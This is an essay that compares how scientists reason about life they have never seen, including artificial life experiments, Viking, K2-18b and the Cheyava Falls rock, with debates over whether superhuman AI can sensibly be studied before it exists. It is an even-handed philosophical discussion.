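In 2005 the engineer Hod Lipson's group built robots from identical 10-centimetre cubes that could swivel and grip one another with magnets. A tower of four cubes could assemble a second tower in about two and a half minutes, as long as someone kept putting new cubes in the right places. In 2025 his group described robots made of magnetic bars that could pick up more bars and add them to their bodies, and called this "robot metabolism".

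Ray and Lipson both started with something that already worked, but in *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random code. They filled a computer's memory with strings of 64 random bytes in a very simple programming language. Most bytes did nothing, but a few were instructions, such as one that copied a byte from one place to another. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end, ran them as one program that could overwrite itself, and separated them again. After millions of these pairings, self-copying programs often appeared and took over the memory, even though no rule favoured copying.

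The paper presented these encounters as an effective way of finding self-copiers. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), who include some of the same researchers, have since checked this in *BFF*. They built a detector that tests whether a program can keep copying itself over strings of random bytes for five generations, then counted how many programs they had to examine, on average, before finding the first self-copier.

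| Where the programs came from | Programs tested per self-copier |
|---|---|
| Encounters between strings | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, every byte value equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, about half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Encounters between programs were better at finding self-copiers than completely random strings, but random strings with more instructions in them did better still. Knierim and colleagues conclude that encounters aren't an unusually powerful way to find self-copiers. This fits an earlier result by John Koza, who found self-copying programs in another language by random search. Encounters are needed for a self-copier to spread, though, because a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite.

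The last row of the table is about 300 times better than the second, entirely because of choices the researchers made. They added the number 64 because each string is 64 bytes long, which makes it easier for a program to line up its copy with the original.

### Cleland's and Boden's objections

Cleland expects little from artificial life because researchers choose one thing that organisms on Earth do, such as reproducing or evolving, describe it so abstractly that a computer or robot can do it too, and then count whatever does it as alive. Their description is more abstract than the middle level she favors, and their success depends on a definition of life that she thinks nobody is justified in using.

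Lipson's cubes "reproduce" only in the sense that a tower stacks four finished cubes, each with its own motor and computer, whereas a bacterium makes its own parts. Similarly, the programming language in *Computational Life* has a built-in instruction for copying, and the shortest copying program is only four bytes long. Molecules have no such instruction, so we can't learn from the experiment how easily copying begins in chemistry.

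I don't think this objection works as well against Tierra.

Ray assumed copying, random changes and competition, but he didn't write the parasites. Their appearance shows that those three conditions are enough to produce parasites, which is a discovery about evolving systems whether or not the programs are alive.

In "Is Metabolism Necessary?" (1999), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three senses of metabolism. The weakest is only depending on energy, as everything physical does, including a running program. A stronger sense is having one's own store of energy and using it for various activities, which a robot with a battery can do. The strongest is using that energy to build and maintain one's own body. Boden argued that life requires the third sense, so programs can't be alive, however well they evolve, because they have no bodies to maintain. Robots might be alive if they made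 and repaired themselves.

Functionalists reply that the pattern of causes and effects is what matters. They can point out that a program in Tierra really does copy itself, so two copies exist afterwards, whereas a weather model only simulates rain. Ray treated processor time as equivalent to energy and memory as equivalent to space, so a functionalist might say that his programs metabolise too.

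The reply is convincing about copying but much less so about metabolism. The computer's power supply and cooling fans keep a Tierra program in existence, and the program does nothing to maintain them. Boden seems right that this is not metabolism in her third sense, but it is harder to show that life requires metabolism in that sense. Every familiar organism has it, or depends on a cell that does, but they all inherited it from the same ancestor and so count as one example. That one example can't establish the functionalist's view that metabolism is dispensable either.

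### Life made in the laboratory

Synthetic biologists avoid the argument about simulation by working with real chemicals. Some have added letters to the genetic alphabet. In 2014 Floyd Romesberg's group gave the bacterium *E. coli* an extra pair, which it copied as long as the researchers supplied the ingredients. In 2019 Benner's group made DNA with eight letters instead of four. Benner wrote in 2021 that his laboratory was trying to build cell-based systems that evolve using genetic molecules unlike standard DNA.

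Other researchers have changed the genetic code itself. In 2025 a team in Cambridge, England, reported a strain of *E. coli* that uses only 57 of the 64 codons, after more than 100,000 changes to its genome. A cell can therefore live with a different code if someone rewrites all the affected genes to match, which supports Crick's explanation of why organisms share one.

Venter's institute tried to find out how few genes a cell needs. By 2016 it had reduced a bacterium to 473 genes, and the researchers didn't know what 149 of them did. Those are the genes one descendant of LUCA needs in favorable laboratory conditions, and they may not be much of a guide to what life needs in general.

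A third approach is to assemble cells from separate molecules. Many groups put DNA inside fatty membranes with the parts needed to make proteins, usually including ribosomes from *E. coli*. In 2024 Christophe Danelon's group got DNA to copy itself and evolve in compartments like these while supplying fresh materials. By the end of 2025, nobody had used such parts to build a cell that could keep growing and dividing without help.

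Cleland argues in her 2019 book that synthetic biology could not solve the N = 1 problem, because its products stay too close to known life. A strain of *E. coli* modified to have six genetic letters, for example, still descends from LUCA, so it isn't a second independent example. Even a cell assembled from scratch wouldn't be very independent if its ribosomes came from bacteria. Nor would mirror-image bacteria, which 38 scientists warned against creating in 2024 because immune systems might not recognise them. Their chiral molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of known life, but their design would be copied from it.

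These experiments still help identify features that life could do without, such as having exactly four genetic letters, but they don't show whether the alternatives would ever arise naturally.

Some researchers have moved further from biology. In 2025 Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard mixed a few simple carbon compounds that organisms don't use, and shone green light on them. The compounds formed small hollow spheres, which grew and released material that formed new spheres. The group reported that the spheres varied and that some lasted better than others. The spheres are clearly not modified bacteria, but it is hard to say whether they are a step towards a second kind of life or just interesting chemistry. The only reason to compare them with life is that they do something organisms on Earth do.

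### Getting out what you put in

A second kind of life built with parts from known organisms isn't independent of the first. If the builders use completely different parts, they need a way to tell whether they have succeeded, and their idea of success comes from life on Earth. A natural organism with a separate origin would be different, because nobody would have chosen its features. Researchers who study a weaker AI system as a stand-in for a stronger one have a similar problem when they design the behaviour they are looking for.

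The difficulty is less serious for claims about what is possible than for claims about what is likely or necessary. *Computational Life* refutes the claim that self-copying programs can't arise unless someone writes them, even though people designed the language. But the first self-copier arrived 300 times sooner after a few changes to the mixture of bytes, so its arrival time is better evidence about the mixture than about life.

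People who build these systems can test how much their assumptions matter by changing them. Knierim and colleagues repeated their experiments in several variants of the language and got very similar results, which suggests that small details matter little. The 2024 team also tried a language called SUBLEQ, whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and uses the result to determine which instruction runs next. People can write self-copying programs in SUBLEQ, but they are much longer, and none appeared on its own.

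## What searches of other worlds have shown

An organism found on another planet could be an independent example of life. But the people who design instruments to look for one have only Earth's organisms to go by.

NASA's two Viking landers, which reached Mars in July and September 1976, remain the only spacecraft to have tested Martian soil for living organisms. People still disagree about what one of the tests found.

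### What Viking measured

Each lander carried three biology experiments. In the labelled release experiment, run by Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, the lander added a little water to a pinch of soil. The water contained simple organic compounds, such as glycine, made with radioactive carbon. Microbes that ate the compounds should have given off radioactive gas, which a counter would detect.

Vance Oyama's gas exchange experiment moistened the soil, then added a richer broth, while an instrument tracked the gases above it. Norman Horowitz suspected that Martian microbes would be adapted to dryness and might not need added water. His pyrolytic release experiment exposed soil to radioactive carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide under a lamp for five days. The lander then heated the soil to test whether anything had built those gases into organic molecules.

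The chemist Klaus Biemann was responsible for a fourth instrument, which heated soil to as much as 500°C and identified the vapours. It was meant to find organic molecules, whether or not they came from life.

| Experiment | Sign sought | Result on Mars | Result with soil heated beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled release | Radioactive gas from the nutrients | Rapid release of gas | Almost no gas |
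| Gas exchange | Changes in the gases above the soil | Oxygen from damp soil, before any broth touched it | Still some oxygen |
| Pyrolytic release | New organic molecules | Small amounts in some runs | Less, but not always none |
| Biemann's instrument | Organic molecules already in the soil | None, apart from traces of two chlorine compounds | Not applicable |

Gas came off the soil soon after the nutrients touched it, as Levin and Straat had hoped. Heating a sample to 160°C for three hours beforehand almost completely prevented the release, and heating one to about 50°C sharply reduced it. Levin argued that the milder heating could kill microbes but would hardly affect most of the soil chemicals that others proposed as an explanation.

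This result met the criteria for detecting life that the team had set before launch. But a second dose of nutrients produced no second burst of gas, and about a fifth of the gas already released disappeared, probably into the damp soil. Growing microbes should have eaten the second dose too, though Levin replied that they might have died by then.

Most of the mission's scientists relied on Biemann's result to settle the matter. His instrument could detect organic molecules at a few parts per billion, and it found none that he thought came from Mars. He attributed the two chlorine compounds to cleaning solvents from Earth. Soil without organic molecules could hardly contain organisms made of them, so the usual conclusion was that some reactive chemical, perhaps hydrogen peroxide, had broken down Levin's nutrients. Levin maintained until his death in 2021 that he had found life.

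### How perchlorate changed the argument

In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found that the soil near the Martian north pole contained about 0.5 per cent perchlorate, a salt of chlorine and oxygen. Perchlorate does little at Martian temperatures, but when heated it releases oxygen and can burn nearby organic matter. Biemann's instrument heated its soil samples, so it may have destroyed organic matter before it could detect it.

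Rafael Navarro-González's group tested this in 2010 by adding perchlorate to soil from Chile's Atacama Desert and heating the mixture much as Viking had. Most of the organic matter turned into water and carbon dioxide, and the rest included the same two chlorine compounds. Biemann disputed this reading of his data, but the Curiosity rover has since found organic molecules in Martian rocks. Viking's failure to find them in 1976 is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the labelled release result.

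Finding organic molecules on Mars doesn't imply life or prove Levin right, because meteorites deliver them there. Perchlorate also suggested a new, non-biological explanation for his results. In 2013 Richard Quinn's group exposed perchlorate to gamma rays, as a substitute for the cosmic rays that hit Mars, and produced chlorine compounds that were more reactive and could release gas from one of Levin's nutrients.

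Cleland (2021), in *Why searching for extraterrestrial life with a universal biosignature detection framework is a mistake*, calls perchlorate the official but very problematic explanation of the labelled release result. She complains that NASA ruled out life because of a misleading measurement and then spent more than 40 years looking for an inorganic chemical to explain the gas. She thinks the right conclusion in 1976 was that the result was "truly ambiguous for life". That seems right, although even without Biemann's instrument, the missing second burst was a reason to doubt that life produced the gas.

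Levin was in effect using a metabolic definition of life, while people who relied on Biemann's instrument also required organic chemistry. Agreeing on criteria before the test, as people also recommend for detecting general AI, didn't help because nobody had agreed what to do if the two definitions gave different answers. A reactive salt can break down nutrients much as a microbe does, and the water in Levin's solution might kill a microbe adapted to an extremely dry planet, so neither a positive nor a negative result could have settled the question alone.

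### Possible fossils in a meteorite

In 1996 David McKay's team at NASA reported possible traces of ancient life in ALH84001, a Martian meteorite that had lain in Antarctica for about 13,000 years. They described carbonate globules, organic molecules, magnetite crystals like those some bacteria make, and worm-like shapes mostly under 100 nanometres wide. They acknowledged that each feature could have a non-living cause, but thought life was the simplest explanation for all of them together.

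Other researchers have since found non-living ways to produce each feature. Heating iron-rich carbonate makes similar magnetite, for instance, and in 2022 Andrew Steele's team attributed the organic molecules to reactions between water and rock. Most specialists no longer accept McKay's interpretation. A common objection was that the shapes were too small to hold a cell's DNA and ribosomes. Their size is a good reason to think they weren't familiar bacteria, but an unfamiliar organism might not have ribosomes.

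### A gas on K2-18b

When a planet orbiting another star crosses in front of that star, astronomers can study the starlight that passes through the planet's atmosphere. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so the planet blocks slightly more light at those wavelengths. Astronomers compare the pattern with models of atmospheres containing different gases.

K2-18b is about 124 light years away and has 8.6 times the Earth's mass. It may have an ocean under a hydrogen atmosphere, or it may be more like a small Neptune with no distinct surface. In April 2025, Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues published *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, which reported signs of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), the related gas dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), or both. On Earth, DMS comes mainly from marine plankton. The team estimated that at least one of the gases made up more than 10 parts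 per million of the atmosphere, thousands of times its level in Earth's air.

The evidence came from a single crossing, which the James Webb Space Telescope observed in mid-infrared light. Its strength was 3σ, which here corresponds to the spectrum being about 20 times more probable under a model with the gases than under one without them. However, such comparisons are limited to the models that researchers have tried.

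Luque, Piaulet-Ghorayeb and colleagues combined the data with earlier near-infrared observations in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025). When they used the original team's version of the spectrum, adding DMS and DMDS made the model slightly less probable. With their own versions, the gases were favoured by 10 or 16 to 1, well short of the roughly 150 to 1 they consider standard for a detection. Ethane fitted the data about as well. Ethane and DMS share a group of atoms that absorbs at the same wavelengths, and starlight readily makes ethane from methane, which K2-18b is known to have.

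Astronomers would need an estimated 26 crossings, give or take 13, to distinguish the proposed features from a flat line at 3σ. The telescope can typically observe four crossings a year.

Hu, Bello-Arufe and colleagues, including Madhusudhan, observed four more crossings in near-infrared light (*A water-rich interior in the temperate sub-Neptune K2-18 b*, 2025). They confirmed methane and carbon dioxide, but the signal for DMS stayed below about 2σ unless they assumed a strong haze. Their chemical models suggested that DMS could form without life in a thick hydrogen atmosphere.

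By September 2026, Madhusudhan's group was making a more modest claim. In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) tested most of the planets' spectra for more than 150 molecules. Ten of the molecules could explain the original K2-18b spectra, and chloroethane, not DMS, fit best. When the group included Luque's versions of the data, only DMS, diethyl sulfide and chloroethane remained candidates in every version. They say more observations are needed to identify the molecules and to learn whether living or non-living processes made them.

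They argue that the signal is real because two other cool planets of similar size have spectra resembling K2-18b's, while seven hot or giant planets don't, which would be odd if the instrument were at fault. This is reasonable but not conclusive. The resemblance is only moderately strong, and the group's own software produced the only spectra of the other two cool planets. If the signal is real, finding it on three planets might also suggest chemistry common to planets of this kind rather than life on all three. No further mid-infrared observation is planned for K2-18b, and only one of the other nine planets has one planned.

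### Spots on a Martian rock

The evidence from Cheyava Falls is more direct because the Perseverance rover has examined the rock up close and drilled a sample from it. The rock is a mudstone in an ancient river channel that fed a lake in Jezero Crater. In September 2025, Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported that it contains organic carbon and millimetre-sized "leopard spots", with rims that probably contain the iron phosphate vivianite and centres that probably contain the iron sulfide greigite.

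The minerals could have formed when organic matter in the mud passed electrons to iron and sulfur. On Earth, microbes in mud get energy from reactions like these and leave the same minerals behind. Organic matter can react with sulfate without microbes, but this normally takes temperatures well above 100°C, and the rock shows no clear sign of having been that hot. Iron can react with organic matter at low temperatures without microbes, and a slow reaction that nobody has tested might also make the sulfide at low temperatures. The team called the spots a potential biosignature and didn't claim to have found life.

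In June 2026 scientists reported much better evidence for the organic carbon. They described hundreds of detections in two mudstones (Gohd, 2026, *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?*). Thompson (2026), in *NASA Mars rover finds record-breaking trove of organic molecules*, reports that the material is macromolecular carbon, which consists of large, tangled networks of carbon atoms. Decayed organisms leave carbon like this, but many meteorites also contain it. The finding confirms that the ingredients for the proposed reactions were there, but it doesn't show whether microbes used them.

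According to *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026), only samples returned to Earth can settle the matter. Laboratories could, for instance, measure the isotopes of sulfur and iron in the spots, since microbes tend to use lighter isotopes. The sample is still on Mars, and in January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund NASA's existing plan to collect it.

### Confidence scales and unknown causes

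James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and his colleagues proposed in 2021 that scientists should report such findings on a scale instead of announcing that they had or hadn't found life. Their Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale has seven levels:

1. Researchers detect a possible sign of life.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the sign in that environment.
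4. They rule out all known non-living sources there.
5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
6. Further observations rule out other explanations that people have proposed since the announcement.
7. Independent observations confirm something that the researchers predicted life would do there.

Cheyava Falls seems to be below level 4. K2-18b is barely on the scale, because astronomers don't agree on which gas they have detected. The scale is more useful for telling the public how much work remains than for saying how probable life is.

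Level 4 refers only to known non-living sources. In 2023 the philosopher Peter Vickers and his colleagues objected that the main problem is the explanations nobody has thought of, especially in a young field that has explored few of the possibilities. Suppose life has a 1% chance of existing on some planet and would certainly produce a particular gas. If non-living chemistry would produce the gas on 0.1% of lifeless planets, then detecting it raises the probability of life to about 91%. Unknown chemistry could make that 0.1% higher, but nobody can calculate by how much. If the true figure were 5%, the probability of life would be only about 17%.

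Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, describes a case that supports the objection. In 2020 researchers proposed phosphine as a sign of life that had no known non-living source on rocky planets. Soon afterwards another team reported it on Venus, and chemists then suggested several ways it could form without life, including reactions of volcanic minerals.

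Kipping also shows why surveying many planets may not help. Let f be the share of planets where life produces the gas and C the chance that something else produces it on any given planet. The share of planets with the gas is then

1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

Astronomers will find the gas on 60% of planets if f is 50% and C is 20%, or if there is no life anywhere and C is 60%. The planned Habitable Worlds Observatory might survey about 25 planets. Kipping calculates that if astronomers start out with no idea about either number, they would need at least about 10,000 planets to get strong evidence of life.

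That starting point is probably too pessimistic, because chemists usually know something about how easily a gas forms. But Kipping finds that the answer can depend heavily on the limit they put on C, and such a limit is hard to justify.

He suggests comparing two groups of planets where non-living sources of the gas are equally common but life is not. If 60% of mild planets have the gas and 20% of sterile ones do, C must be 20%, and the formula gives 50% for f. With 24 planets, about a quarter of the possible outcomes would be strong evidence of life. Two suitable groups are hard to find. Binet and colleagues' seven uninhabitable planets, for example, couldn't serve as the comparison group for K2-18b because their heat or size would also change the non-living chemistry.

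### Signs that don't depend on Earth's chemistry

Researchers can also look for agnostic biosignatures, which are proposed signs of life that don't assume Earth's biochemistry. Walker and Davies (2016), in *The "Hard Problem" of Life*, suggest that the features common to all life may involve information rather than particular chemicals.

Walker went on to help develop assembly theory with the chemist Lee Cronin. The theory's central measure is the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts when anything already built can be used again. Taking letters as the parts, the word ABRACADABRA takes seven steps:

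1. A + B = AB
2. AB + R = ABR
3. ABR + A = ABRA
4. ABRA + C = ABRAC
5. ABRAC + A = ABRACA
6. ABRACA + D = ABRACAD
7. ABRACAD + ABRA = ABRACADABRA

Adding one letter at a time would take ten steps. The last step saves three because ABRA is already available.

For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. The number of possible molecules grows enormously with each step, so undirected chemistry should rarely make many copies of the same complicated one. Organisms can, because they have inherited machinery that does it. In 2021 Stuart Marshall, Cronin, Walker and others estimated the index of about a hundred molecules by breaking them apart in a mass spectrometer, and tested mixed samples, including material from a meteorite. Only samples from living things, or made from them, scored above about 15. The team proposed that finding many copies of any molecule above that threshold would be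 evidence of life.

Critics have attacked both the threshold and the theory. In 2024 Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated that some large clusters of atoms in minerals could exceed 15 without life. Hector Zenil's group argues that the index does no better than standard measures of how far data can be compressed. Defenders of the index reply that compression measures don't describe how an object could physically form.

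Hazen's objection is more serious for astrobiologists than the charge of unoriginality, because an unoriginal measure can still work. Defenders can answer that nobody has found such mineral clusters in large numbers as separate molecules, or they can limit the threshold to organic molecules, which would make the test less agnostic. Researchers also chose the threshold of 15 by measuring Earth's organisms and a fairly small collection of non-living samples, so it has some of the weakness that the theory was supposed to avoid. Kipping doubts that anyone can be certain what non-living matter can't do.

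Small molecules score low on the index even when organisms make them, and DMS has only three atoms other than hydrogen. The index also requires mass spectrometry, which Kipping points out the Habitable Worlds Observatory won't have, so it may be most useful on missions to Mars or the icy moons.

### Searching for anomalies

Cleland opposes any universal framework for detecting life. Her 2021 essay replies to a NASA-affiliated group that wanted one partly to avoid false positives and false negatives. She argues that no such framework can do this because we know of only one example of life, the N = 1 problem. She worries that scientists will classify a truly new form of life as non-living and stop investigating it. She would rather they used tentative criteria to look for anomalies and then studied those further.

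Her criticism applies to level 3 of the CoLD scale, where researchers must show that life could produce the sign. They can do that for familiar microbes, but signs of a truly unfamiliar organism might never get past level 2. The scale doesn't require researchers to abandon a case that stalls there, though, so the two approaches are compatible if researchers treat a case at a low level as still open.

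In the comments, a reader called Daniel asked how anyone could find Cleland's anomalies without some list of signs to look for. Jan Spacek answered that searchers need a different list for each environment and should revise it whenever they find something unexpected. This is sensible, but it means that searchers can only recognize an anomaly if they already have expectations. Another commenter, Kevin Devine, gave an example. Genetic molecules in water probably need a chain with repeating electric charges, as DNA has, and Benner has described a device for catching such chains whatever their chemical letters. The device wouldn't work in Titan's liquid methane, where molecules like DNA don't dissolve.

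The aftermath of Viking is the best argument for Cleland's advice. Levin proposed repeating his experiment with the two mirror-image forms of each nutrient in separate chambers. Most reactive chemicals would react with both forms alike, whereas organisms on Earth usually prefer one, so a preference for either form would have been interesting. No mission in the 50 years since has tried this fairly cheap way to follow up an ambiguous result.

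### What finding nothing would establish

If a share f of suitable planets have a detectable biosphere, the chance of finding none among 40 planets picked at random is (1 − f)⁴⁰. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 7.2%. Finding no biospheres on 40 such planets would therefore put f below about 7% at 95% confidence, provided that astronomers had not missed any detectable ones.

Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025), in *What if we find nothing?*, use a stricter standard of 99.9%. They find that about 40 perfect observations would put the share below 20%, and about 80 below 10%. The limits are looser for surveys of a more realistic size. If the Habitable Worlds Observatory found no oxygen on 20 planets, the share with detectable oxygen could be as high as 23%. If a smaller version of LIFE, a proposed European-led mission, found none on its six planets, the share could be as high as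 57%.

They then consider two kinds of error. Some planets might not belong in the survey, such as a small Neptune mistaken for a rocky planet. Astronomers can make up for this by observing more planets, and if half don't belong, they need twice as many. In this model, misreading 5% of the results is worse than including 50% of the wrong planets. If astronomers think 20% of their negatives might be wrong, the most cautious assumption is that 20% of those planets do have life. Their best estimate can then never fall below 20%, however many planets they observe.

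That severe conclusion depends on counting mistakes as a share of all negative results. If astronomers instead miss half of the planets that have life, they make few mistakes when life is rare. The chance of finding nothing becomes (1 − f/2)⁴⁰, and the 95% limit rises from about 7% to 14%, but the limit still falls as they observe more planets. This second assumption seems more natural for faint signals, but astronomers would have to know how many biospheres they were missing, which is hard without a second example of life.

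A negative result also applies only to the sign astronomers looked for. Earth had microbes for well over a billion years before oxygen built up in its air, so a distant observer looking for oxygen during that time would have recorded the planet as lifeless. Angerhausen and colleagues therefore consider "What share of planets have life?" an ill-posed question for a survey like this. They suggest asking about something observable, such as methane and oxygen together, though they admit the answer would be less informative.

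If the galaxy has 300 million suitable planets, a fairly cautious estimate, then the 7% limit set by a perfect search that found nothing would still allow about 21 million inhabited ones. Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, conclude that a null result should hardly change anyone's beliefs about how common life is in the galaxy. After a single confirmed detection nearby, however, someone who began with no opinion should be more than 95% confident that the galaxy has over 100,000 inhabited planets, or somewhat less confident if life can travel between stars.

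## The argument for studying superhuman AI in advance, and its critics

Chyba and Hand defended astrobiology partly by pointing out that scientists often look for things nobody has shown to exist. People who study superhuman AI can defend their work similarly. No such system exists, but they want to know how one might behave, and how to keep it under control, before anyone builds it.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives two reasons to study the safety of general AI before knowing whether it will ever exist. The pragmatic reason is that it might arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe. The scientific reason is that the nature of superhuman intelligence is worth understanding in any case, much as pure mathematics is.

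Some critics reply roughly as Simpson did to the exobiologists. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares proposing specific safety measures to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars".

### The argument in steps

The argument from astrobiology goes roughly like this:

1. It can be reasonable to study a kind of thing before anyone has confirmed an instance of it.
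2. It is reasonable if accepted theory limits what the thing could be like, researchers can observe related things, they can say what would count as an instance, and their results can change their minds.
3. Astrobiology meets these four conditions.
4. Research on superhuman AI meets them too.
5. Research on superhuman AI is therefore reasonable.

The first step comes from Chyba and Hand. The four conditions are reconstructed from what made examples like the search for the Higgs boson sensible. Cleland doesn't make this argument about AI in her 2019 book. She would probably want to relax the third condition, since she thinks astrobiologists should search with tentative criteria.

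*Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026) compares the two fields. Several theories can account for the same behaviour in a machine, just as living and non-living processes can account for the same gas in an atmosphere. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that researchers in both fields have trouble interpreting their evidence.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. Researchers can observe related things, including people and existing AI systems, but the condition about theory is harder to meet. Some people compare superhuman AI to black holes, which physicists studied by putting extreme values into equations that worked for ordinary stars and planets. AI researchers can do something similar by assuming that a system has found the best possible strategy for some goal, then working out what that strategy would be. But physicists had tested general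 relativity before they relied on it to describe black holes. Nobody has a comparably well-tested theory of how real, imperfect AI systems change as they approach the ideal.

### Curing a disease that has not appeared

In 2021 Adam Shimi, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people want), asked readers to imagine trying to cure a disease that didn't exist yet. Nobody could collect data on it or test drugs against it. Shimi thought alignment looked even more hopeless, because researchers were trying to solve a new kind of problem in a technology that nobody had built.

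Scientists normally propose a claim about the world and then test it. Engineers often try a solution, see how it fails and fix it. Alignment researchers can do both with existing systems, but their experiments directly test only claims about those systems. They need a further argument to show that a result will hold for a much stronger system. Shimi concluded that the usual methods are still useful, but that people have to think harder about what each result shows.

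Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, lists six common assumptions that may fail for alignment. Two are especially relevant here. The first is that researchers have direct access to what they study. Geologists and archaeologists often lack this too, because the events they study are over. The second is that people can safely learn from failure. Apollo engineers tested many parts until they broke, then fixed and retested them. But if the first serious failure of a superhuman AI were a catastrophe, nobody could fix it and try again.

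Researchers can't study a superhuman AI directly until it exists, which is a reason to wait, but waiting is risky because the first failure could be dangerous. This reply to the critics assumes that an early failure could be catastrophic, which they dispute. If failures start small, engineers can learn from them in the usual way. Shimi allows for this by counting as useful alignment research any attempt to show that trial and error would be safe.

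Shimi also suggested borrowing methods from theoretical computer science, where researchers learn about problems by comparing their difficulty. Someone who can't run five kilometres can't run a marathon. Similarly, if people can't describe a fixed goal precisely enough for a powerful AI to pursue it safely, they will presumably find it at least as hard to describe a goal that keeps changing.

Another example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's capabilities don't determine its goals. Shimi uses it as a quick check on arguments that a sufficiently clever AI would automatically do what people want. An AI could understand what people want without caring about it, so anyone who makes such an argument has to explain why the AI would care.

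This resembles Mariscal's approach to universal biology, because it involves asking what a claim depends on instead of counting cases. It is good for finding mistakes in arguments, but it reveals little about which systems people will build.

### Whether the subject makes sense

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, in effect denies that research on superhuman AI meets the third condition. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Mueller argues that the idea of general AI is an illusion. In Mueller's view, people lack a coherent idea of unlimited, all-purpose machine intelligence, wrongly attribute human desires such as self-preservation to machines, and assume that better calculation would bring power over physical resources and institutions.

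If the concept of general AI really is incoherent, studying it is more like looking for the largest whole number than looking for microbes on Mars, which could at least exist. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) are milder in *Position*, where they call general AI a highly contested goal and argue that concentrating on it makes researchers worse at choosing useful goals.

The best reply to Mueller is to stop relying on the concept of intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad, himself a critic, notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that people may be able to restate the arguments without it. They can ask instead about particular abilities, such as designing AI systems or breaking into computers. A chess program is superhuman at chess whatever intelligence turns out to be, and researchers can ask what would happen if one system were that good at many other things.

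This answers the charge of incoherence, but not Mueller's other two objections. A list of abilities doesn't show that a system would want to preserve itself, or that it could do much in the physical world, so those claims need separate arguments.

### Whether intelligence would explode

Thorstad criticizes the singularity hypothesis, the claim that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but thinks the hypothesis's defenders haven't justified the growth they expect to follow.

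Bostrom's version of the hypothesis uses a simple formula:

rate of improvement = effort / difficulty

Suppose an AI does the work of improving itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. The result then depends on how the difficulty changes:

| Difficulty of the next improvement | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Proportional to I² | Reaches infinity in a finite time |
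| Stays the same | Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | Linear |

Bostrom used the assumption in the first row, which he justified by supposing that computing systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. In one example, intelligence reached infinity after 18 months. Nothing really becomes infinite, so this means that growth is extremely fast until the model stops applying.

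Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed for each doubling of hardware capacity rose about eighteen-fold. Other fields show a similar pattern. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one.

He also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can't run more than ten times faster. Performance also doesn't improve in proportion to computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains.

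Thorstad adds that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence, because fast growth often slows down. In 1960 a well-known model predicted that the human population would become infinite in 2026.

These are good reasons to doubt Bostrom's model, but the argument for studying superhuman AI doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. AI could come to outperform the best human experts through ordinary progress, and Thorstad doesn't say this is impossible. He commends attempts to argue that AI is dangerous without relying on the singularity hypothesis, though he thinks they have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, people have longer to respond, and a single system is less likely to gain control of everything.

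Thorstad's evidence about hardware shows that improvements tend to get harder, but it doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion could happen. Chips kept improving despite the eighteen-fold increase in difficulty because companies kept putting in more effort. AI systems that can do research would add to that effort, both by getting better and by running as many copies. An explosion depends on whether effort could grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, and it is reasonable to be unsure about that.

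El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that people should have become more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, because nobody has seen sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good suggested it. But only the last few years provide much evidence either way, because before then no machine could do useful AI research, so even people who expected an explosion would have predicted no sustained self-improvement yet.

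El Louadi's stronger evidence is that people devised all the main advances in AI design between 2023 and 2025. By November 2026 other sceptics were treating self-improvement as something to measure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly. They see rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers, but a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

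They plan to repeat the test regularly as models improve. The fourth condition requires this kind of work, because people on either side could change their minds if the reviewers began accepting the papers or kept rejecting them for years.

### The missing steps to extinction

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), suppose for the sake of argument that superhuman AI is possible, then ask how it could kill everyone. They say that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that superior intelligence has not been the deciding factor. For instance, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the animals that died out were presumably more intelligent than plants.

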